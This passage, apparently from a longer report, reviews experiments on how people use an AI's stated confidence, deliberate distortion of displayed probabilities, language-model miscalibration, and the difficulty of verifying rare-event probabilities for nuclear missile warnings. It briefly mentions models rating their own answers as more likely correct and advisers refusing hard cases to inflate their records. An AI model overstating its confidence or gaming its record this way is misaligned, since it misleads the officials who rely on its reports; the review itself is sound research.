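Many AI programs can state their *confidence* in an answer, meaning the probability that it is right. This differs from the analytic confidence in intelligence reports. In most experiments, people follow an AI more when its stated confidence is higher, but this only sometimes improves their decisions. Some researchers have therefore tried deliberately distorting the numbers to compensate for how people use them.

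### The number shown and the number felt

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use an AI's probabilities differently once the AI is calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw an AI's estimate of the chance of rain for 20 different days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, before and after seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay. The AI's original probabilities were off by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. A standard relabeling method cut both errors to less than 1 point.

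Calibration barely changed how closely people's choices followed the AI, which Nizri and colleagues measured as the correlation between the AI's probabilities and people's ratings. This is not very surprising, because a correlation depends heavily on the order of the cases, and relabeling the outputs, as with Detector C in the twenty-image example, doesn't change that order.

A second adjustment made more difference. It comes from *prospect theory*, an account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If a display shows a probability *p*, people act as if it were

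w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans. The weight given to a displayed 90% is then 0.9^0.71 / (0.9^0.71 + 0.1^0.71)^(1/0.71) = 0.928 / 1.177 = 0.79, so a displayed 90% has only as much influence as 79% should.

The adjustment inverts this formula, so a true 79% is shown as about 90%. In both experiments, people's choices followed the adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones. Their stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the two kinds of number.

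People can follow a model's forecasts more closely without making better decisions. Someone who cancels too readily at every level of risk can still have a perfect correlation with the forecasts. The rain experiment didn't specify how bad it was to get wet or stay home, so no cancellation could be judged right or wrong. The loan officers could win or lose up to 10 cents on each decision, but Nizri and colleagues compared the displays by correlation and trust, not by earnings.

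The adjustment could also be dangerous for rare threats, because it shrinks small probabilities. By the same formula, a true 0.5% chance of an attack would appear as about 0.06%. In the earlier example of four military actions, the threshold for alerting crews was 0.1%, so an officer who compared the displayed 0.06% with it would not alert them, even though the true probability was above the threshold. The adjustment misleads anyone who uses the number in a calculation, though it suits someone who acts on how large the number feels.

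### More selective trust, with mixed results

An earlier experiment found that people can respond sensibly to an AI's confidence without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 participants to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each participant chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Some participants also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, stated as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

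People who saw the score used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Their final predictions were no more accurate, probably because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. People usually agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high, and on low-confidence cases their own predictions were even less reliable than the AI's. Confidence scores should help more when the person has information that the AI lacks, as Petrov did.

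Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had better results with a similar task in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 participants to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
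| Its answer and its accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues separately recruited the group that worked without an AI, so the fairest comparison for the 82.5% is the 79% scored by people who saw only the AI's answer.

The researchers had also chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that it was overconfident in four and suitably unsure in the other four. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing the AI's confidence multiplied people's odds of following wrong advice by about 2.8 when the AI was overconfident and lowered them by about 40% when it was suitably unsure. These effects roughly canceled out, and most of the benefit of showing confidence came from people following more of the AI's correct advice. An AI that was overconfident in most of its mistakes would have done more harm.

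The usefulness of a probability also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten visual puzzles or ten logic questions, along with help from an AI that answered six of the ten correctly. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer were right 60.5% of the time, the best result of any group but not significantly better than seeing the AI's answer alone. On the logic questions, people were right 47% of the time with probabilities, 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with an explanation written by a language model. A low probability gives people a reason to be careful but, unlike an explanation, no argument to check.

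For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was well above that of the next best answer, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people had missed, which is an argument for showing probabilities with advice. But each group had only 20 people, and the researchers scored the rule afterward without testing it on new people.

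Better discrimination may help more than better calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that people make better decisions when an AI's confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Overreacting to a bare verdict

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to an AI that gives no probability. They showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI then reported "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

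Suppose a verdict of "over 21" should quadruple the odds. An ideal user who started at 50% would then move 30 points, to 80%, while one who started at 5% would move only 12 points, to 17%. Participants instead moved furthest when the verdict contradicted something they were almost certain about, even when the researchers told them how accurate the AI was.

Before an alarm, officers at a missile-warning center are normally almost certain that no attack is under way. If they react to a bare "attack" verdict the way these participants reacted to surprising ones, they will believe it far more than the low base rate justifies. However, the participants may have been right to revise their beliefs so much, since people who say "5%" are often overconfident, as the NATO officials were. Kovach and colleagues didn't test a display with a probability, so we don't know from their experiment whether showing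 "1%" would prevent the overreaction.

### Showing people a set of possible answers

A prediction set, or list of possible answers, can also express an AI's uncertainty. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists in a randomized trial. Some people saw sets that were longer when the AI was less sure, while others saw fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the varying sets, which suggests they used the AI's uncertainty. But the trial compared one kind of list with another, so it can't show whether a list is better than a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a set is unclear.

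A related approach limits what people can do instead of telling them what may be true. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI rates the possible actions and offers the person a shorter list at each step. The main result is that this improves people's sequential decisions. For a warning system, such a list could leave out a strike whenever the evidence was too weak, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

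### How chatbots express doubt

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can express doubt in ordinary words, but these have the same problem as "serious possibility" did in 1951. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people interpreted the same words as a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. After researchers accounted for this, people also interpreted them as a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. A nuclear attack is both rare and severe, which would have opposite effects, so it is hard to predict how an officer would read "possible attack".

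Percentages can be ambiguous too. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One user thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." An officer who read a missile warning this way might not check it against radar.

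Warren and colleagues then tested confidence labels, percentages, wording and source information with 5,151 people. The displays slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people found an answer, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions about the chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about decisions.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured decisions by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, others about each step of its reasoning, and others about each word.

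None of the three uncertainty displays reliably made people more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, and those who saw the uncertainty of each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer sources. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. But each display used a different method to calculate the model's uncertainty, so the level of detail may not fully explain the differences.

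Small changes in wording can affect how much people rely on an AI's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. General warnings seem to affect people's feelings about an AI more than their judgment. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, but hardly changed people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI.

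Well-chosen words can't help much if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that this problem extends beyond English.

### Exaggerating on purpose

If people underuse good advice, a designer could compensate by making the AI overstate its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice was presented as an AI's but was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which made it roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate.

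In a first round, people changed their answers only about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting curve exaggerated the confidence of the advice. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence.

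The exaggeration generally improved people's final accuracy, especially where the advice was best. In a second test with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. But the advice was right more often than unaided participants in all four tasks, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The same exaggeration could do harm if the user were an expert who knew more than the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their method can mislead users and said it was not yet suitable for practical use.

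Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Their participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In a second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. The table shows how many people recognized the AI's bias and how much its advice improved their accuracy.

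| AI's average confidence | Recognized the bias, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Recognized the bias, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

The two studies probably disagree because this AI was only slightly better than the people it advised. Persuading them to follow it more often therefore helped little, and they accepted more of its mistakes.

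Telling people about the bias hardly helped. Those using the overconfident AI trusted its answers less, even though it was still right 70% of the time. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its good advice. People who caught a warning system exaggerating could likewise come to trust even its accurate reports less.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can learn to correct some kinds of bias if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch an animation of colored dots for one second, then see which color an AI considered most common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The animation contained equal numbers of each color, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Each person saw one of four patterns of AI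 confidence for 50 rounds.

| Confidence pattern | Correct in the first 10 rounds | Correct in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. But when the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of people never learned to correct for this, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

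These were very favorable conditions for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and its confidence separated the two almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none. A missile-warning crew that has never seen a real attack can't learn in this way what a "90%" from its system means.

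People may even learn to estimate probabilities better from an underconfident AI. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practiced with feedback, then saw the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally made 120 judgments without its help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only verdicts.

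Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. A calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain about most images, but novices who are right about 70% of the time shouldn't be that certain. Nearly half of the participants' early estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, and those who saw the cautious AI learned to give fewer of these extreme answers. They improved no more than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

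This experiment tested learning, not decisions made with an AI's help. It suggests a cautious AI could be useful for training new staff, but it doesn't show that a warning system should understate its confidence during an alert.

### Should a display distort its numbers?

The argument for distorting an AI's stated confidence is that a displayed probability is useful only for its effect on people. If people respond too weakly to a calibrated 70% and would make better choices if shown 85%, insisting on the accurate number seems to put the AI's calibration ahead of the quality of people's decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their method to a nudge, and their experiment is evidence that such a nudge can work.

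But the distortion is right only for the harms and habits the designer assumed. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of alert are real, but guards ignore any alert displayed as less than 80%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, displaying 85% is an improvement, because ten alerts then lead to three needless responses instead of seven missed threats. At another site, a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so guards should respond only when an alert is at least 80% likely to be real, and they should ignore these alerts. Ignoring ten of them would mean seven misses, but guards who see 85% respond, and the three false alarms do as much harm as 12 misses.

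Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that designers could account for harmful mistakes when choosing how to distort the AI's stated confidence. The designer would then be setting the user's action threshold without telling them. A recommendation display also applies a threshold, but openly, so officials can examine and change it.

Distorted probabilities also cause errors in later calculations. If a system displays 85% when it should display 70%, the odds become 17 to 3 instead of 7 to 3, which is too high by a factor of about 2.4. If an officer starts from the displayed figure and correctly adjusts for an independent radar report, the final odds will still be too high by the same factor. If several sensors overstated the probability, the errors would multiply.

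Designers may also have to keep the distortion secret for it to stay useful. Users who get enough feedback can learn to correct for it, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, which would cancel the intended benefit. Users who are told about it may stop trusting the system's good advice. If threats are rare, users might never discover the distortion, but the designers would have no record of real attacks to help them learn whether it was working.

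Li and colleagues leave open whether well-intentioned distortion should be allowed, and they call for an industry standard. For warnings of catastrophic threats, the case against distortion is much stronger, because governments need to combine evidence and use separate thresholds for separate actions. A calibrated probability with advice, which did well in Bolton and Katok's game, could correct some of the same human errors without hiding anything. None of these experiments compared that combination directly with a distorted probability, which would be the fairest test of whether distortion still has any advantage.

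## Can an AI's probabilities be trusted for events that almost never happen?

Checking whether an AI's probabilities are calibrated requires a record of past cases. For rain or loan defaults, a few hundred forecasts are enough for a rough check. No such record exists for nuclear attacks, and the probabilities that matter most are close to 0% or 100%, where checking requires the most data.

### Measuring calibration

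The simplest check is a *reliability diagram*. It groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened against the group's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, collected the data for such a diagram. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

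| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the size of each group:

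ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |average stated probability − share that happened|

Here the expected calibration error (ECE) is 51 percentage points. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found only nine. Still, its AUC was 71%, so its probabilities were fairly good at separating the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't.

The ECE depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Suppose a program assigns a probability of 51% to each of 100 events, of which 41 happen, and 59% to each of another 100, of which 69 happen. Each set of forecasts is off by 10 percentage points, but if one group covers 50–59%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

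The Brier score, used earlier to grade officials' estimates, needs no groups. It also rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Grouping the forecasts by their exact value splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base rate × (1 − base rate)

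The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, so it is large when the forecaster separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The last part depends only on the events, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three detectors in the twenty-image example.

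| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 points | 0 points | 47 points |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.257 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.382 |

Detector B has a perfect ECE although it gives every image the same 30%. It also has a better Brier score than Detector C, which ranks the images well and needs only relabeling. So neither number alone is a safe guide to which detector to buy. Repairing calibration may also hardly change the Brier score. When Nizri and colleagues removed most of their rain program's calibration error, its Brier score fell only from 0.153 to 0.142.

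### Averages that hide the extremes

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are averages over all forecasts, so they can be nearly perfect even when the few forecasts that matter are badly wrong. Suppose an adviser covers 100,000 watches. On 99,990 of them it gives an attack almost no chance, and no attack happens. On the other ten it reports a 99.9% chance, but only five are real attacks, so a government that launched a strike whenever it reported 99.9% would be wrong half the time. The ECE is still only 0.005 percentage points and the Brier score 0.00005, both close to the perfect score of zero.

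The Brier score also barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an attack is 1% and the adviser reports 0.005%, the danger looks 200 times smaller than it is, and an officer using the earlier threshold of 0.01% would not check the other sensors. Yet this error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score, the same as reporting 51% when the true chance is 50%. A *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes the 0.005% report more than 200 times as heavily as the 51% report. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another family of scores for very small probabilities.

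Weather forecasters have the same problem. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), forecasts may be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes. One test is to compare the actual number of extreme events with the number the forecasts implied. This works for record heat because there are many places and summers to count.

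### How many cases it takes

Suppose an adviser's "99.9%" reports are wrong with probability *e*. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out error rates that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the largest error rate that remains possible:

e ≈ 3 / n

To support a claim of being "99.9% sure", an adviser would need about 3,000 cases in which it was that sure and an attack followed every time. If it was wrong once, it would need about 4,700 cases in total. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no such cases.

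Quiet watches are plentiful, but they test only how often the system raises false alarms, and there are too few of them to confirm very low rates. In the earlier table of four military actions, the cut-off for a strike implied one false alarm in 50 billion watches. Confirming that rate would take 150 billion watches without a false alarm, or about 137 million years at three watches a day.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand readings from one cloudy night may amount to a single test, just as Oko's five missile warnings amounted to little more than one.

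Tests of AI models have the same limit on a smaller scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and the top five models gave at least one right answer in every group. By the rule above, a perfect record on 136 groups is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.2%, or 2.7% by the paper's slightly stricter formula.

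### Doubt about the model itself

A probability also depends on the model behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving the chance of it if the calculation is right. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is

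P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may even be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

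The same formula lowers very high probabilities. Suppose an adviser reports a 99.99% chance of an attack, but given that report, there is a 1% chance that its model has failed and the report is worthless. If it has failed, the chance of an attack is the base rate, 1 in 100,000. The usable probability is 0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.00001 × 0.01, or about 99.0%, well below the 99.9% threshold for a strike used earlier. Even a report of 100% would give only about 99%. The 99.99% report would stay above the threshold only if the chance of a failed model were under 0.09%.

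Even the assumed 1% chance that a 99.99% report comes from a failure is optimistic. If the model failed and reported 99.99% in 1 of every 10,000 watches, the usable probability would be only about 9%, the same as for the two sensors that shared a weakness. For the chance of failure to be as low as 1%, the model could falsely report 99.99% in only about 1 of every 10 million watches.

Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. Oko's failure in 1983 was mostly in the model, which did not allow for sunlight on high clouds. Calculation errors can also stay hidden until conditions are unusual. For nine years, a standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists. A warning system may run for decades without the conditions that would expose its worst mistake.

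Extra uncertainty could move an estimate in either direction, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already extreme, practically any other value is less extreme. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, so some calculations are still useful. If two separately built advisers each have a 1% chance of having failed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is 0.01%. The usable probability is then about 99.98%, which is enough for the strike threshold. However, it is difficult to find two advisers that don't share their mistakes.

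### How well AI forecasts ordinary events

AI programs now forecast many ordinary events about as well as the best people do. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026. Given the variation between questions, this gap could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

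On ForecastBench, another comparison, AI systems now likely match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, some of the questions come from prediction platforms, and others are about how data series such as share prices or conflict records will change.

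These results are strong evidence of general forecasting skill, but they contain little information about extreme probabilities. The teams competed on only 99 questions in spring 2026. Metaculus gives the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical topic. Even if a bot had been certain about all 99 answers and right every time, its record would support a claim of only 97% accuracy.

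The evidence on language models' stated confidence is much less favorable, and the direction of the error varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random among the four options and always reports 25% confidence.

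Models can also be underconfident when they forecast future events. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches. All four were underconfident, since their favorites won more often than their probabilities implied, though the tournament also had fewer upsets than bookmakers expected. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that frontier models have been overconfident on prediction markets, and that longer reasoning made this worse. A correction learned from the football forecasts would therefore make the market forecasts worse, and nobody knows which correction an attack warning needs.

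### Why the record doesn't carry over

Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, and a good record covers only cases like those in the group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes a 1998 proof that a program can keep its expected calibration error (ECE) low on future events under very mild assumptions. Broadly, such a program uses its past errors to raise or lower later forecasts in similar situations. This requires known outcomes, so a program that has never seen an attack can't correct its attack probabilities this way, even if it has learned from many football results.

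Some philosophers and economists have doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the skeptics, but note the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it seems depends on which events it is compared with. The reply is right in principle, but the probability that a missile alarm is real depends on the comparison chosen. The alarm looks false when compared with past satellite warnings of a nuclear attack, none of which was real. It looks more credible when compared with sudden military attacks in general, because officials wrongly dismissed the warning signs of some of them. A forecaster has no record of nuclear attacks to show which comparison works better.

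There is also direct evidence that skill on ordinary questions can fail when a trend breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 language models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities such as treasury and territory in a simulated strategy game. Models with higher scores on general tests made better forecasts over short periods (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse ones over the longest period (−0.42).

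The more capable models detected rapid growth and projected it forward too confidently, so their upper estimates were far too high when growth stopped. This also happened with simulated epidemics and in 1,339 real measles seasons, but not when growth was linear. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform would end hyperinflation, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high.

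On yes-or-no questions about the same game, the more capable models had better Brier scores, so a standard test would have missed the problem. Telling the models what they were forecasting helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. Tension in an international crisis may also build quickly and then suddenly ease, though Merrill and colleagues did not test a crisis.

### Right once and right every time

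An adviser that does well on average may also fail on a slightly different version of a familiar case. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. By that measure, the five models averaged 85.8%. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so error rates on other easy questions should be lower.

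If each try had an independent 3% chance of error, a model would get all 16 tries right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so asking it again would not have revealed those mistakes. Different models also failed on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

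Adding a second AI may therefore do little to reduce doubt. The four models in the World Cup study also picked the same result in 92% of matches. Asking an AI to review its own warning may be even worse, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models rated answers as more likely to be correct when they appeared as the model's own instead of a user's.

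### Testing without real attacks

Simulated attacks can replace some of the missing cases. Engineers can generate thousands, vary the weather and the number of missiles, and measure how many the adviser detects. They can also estimate the rate of failures too rare to find by repeated testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers harmful outputs that a model produces between once in 100,000 and once in a billion tries. Its method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened, the whole series happens once in 100,000 tries.

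A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Oko would have scored very well in a simulator whose designers had not considered sunlight on high clouds. In Axelsson's survey, intrusion detectors similarly did much worse on attacks that were new to them. An enemy can also choose an attack that looks unlike the simulated ones.

Recorded false alarms are valuable because they came from nature or faulty equipment rather than a test designer. Replaying the 1983 data would show whether a new adviser makes Oko's mistake. But there are few such incidents, and engineers who know about them will already have corrected for them. Years of ordinary sensor data are a better test of mistakes nobody has anticipated.

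### Reporting the likelihood ratio

An adviser could report only the strength of its evidence, for example that a reading is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one. Officials would then combine this likelihood ratio with their own estimate of how probable an attack was beforehand. Engineers can test the hit rate in simulations and the false-alarm rate during quiet watches, but they can't test the base rate, which remains a political judgment. Reporting only the ratio would also avoid the problem hospitals had with sepsis scores, where the same number meant different things at different sites.

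The 3/*n* rule still limits the likelihood ratio the engineers can support. Suppose a system detects 99% of simulated attacks and goes ten years, or about 11,000 watches, without a false alarm. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.027%, so the record supports a likelihood ratio of about 3,600. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack to about 3.5%. The true probability could be far higher, but nobody could show that from this record. By the thresholds in the earlier table, 3.5% is enough to justify checking other sensors and alerting crews, but not dispersing aircraft or launching a strike.

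The base rate is just as uncertain. If officials believed a crisis had made an attack ten times as likely, the same alarm would imply a 27% probability of attack. Reporting a likelihood ratio at least makes this assumption visible to the people responsible for it, but they must then do a calculation that many would get wrong under pressure.

### Ranges and refusals

Officials can see from a range such as "90% to 99.99%" that the model's estimate is uncertain, and whether more information might change their decision. They still have to choose a number, since an ideal user who had to act at once would average over the range. A range also has to be calibrated. Conformal prediction, the method behind the prediction sets described earlier, guarantees how often its ranges contain the truth, but only under *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one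 of the old ones. An unprecedented attack breaks that condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

An adviser could also decline to give a number when a reading is unlike anything in its tests. This is more accurate than an invented 99.99%, but an unfamiliar reading might come from a real attack. The refusal therefore has to prompt a check, or it would have the same effect as a missed alarm. Refusals also need to count in the adviser's record, or designers could improve that record by having the adviser refuse difficult cases. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a 25% guess because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused the most difficult questions.

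### Is an unverifiable number worse than none?

All this supports a serious objection to reporting probabilities. If nobody can check a displayed 99.99%, its decimals suggest a precision it doesn't have, and a frightened leader may trust it more than a bare verdict of "attack", which officials can at least recognize as somebody's judgment.

A yes-or-no verdict depends on the same uncertain probability but hides it. If designers set an alarm to call for a strike only above 99.9%, every alarm implies a probability above 99.9%, with no better evidence behind it. Hiding the number doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and it makes the estimate harder to question. In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers acknowledged that concerns about false precision "can be real", but said that using words or coarse scales made geopolitical forecasts less accurate.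 Her coauthor Jeffrey Friedman said that precise numbers improved accuracy especially for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

The reply refutes the claim that verdicts are safer because they avoid unverifiable probabilities, but it does not justify displaying 99.99%. Mellers and Friedman studied forecasts whose outcomes they could check, and even the rare events in such a study are far more common than nuclear attacks. A system with the ten-year record above could instead report that, given the assumed base rate, its tests support a probability of at least 3.5%, and that it has no evidence for a more exact figure.

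## What should an AI adviser report during a nuclear alert?

During a nuclear alert, an AI adviser's report has to help people who may have only minutes to act. Past failures of the American warning system, which is among the best documented, suggest what the report should contain.

### From a satellite to the president

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how a missile warning reaches the US president. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within seconds of launch and track the missile while its engines burn. Ground-based radars detect it independently once it rises above their horizon. Officers at the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) compare the two kinds of data with current intelligence. Their assessment then goes up the chain of command to the president.

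Using both heat and radar sensors is called *dual phenomenology*, because they respond to different physical phenomena. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the American system automatically generates an alert when readings pass preset thresholds, but only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The alert therefore begins as a yes-or-no verdict.

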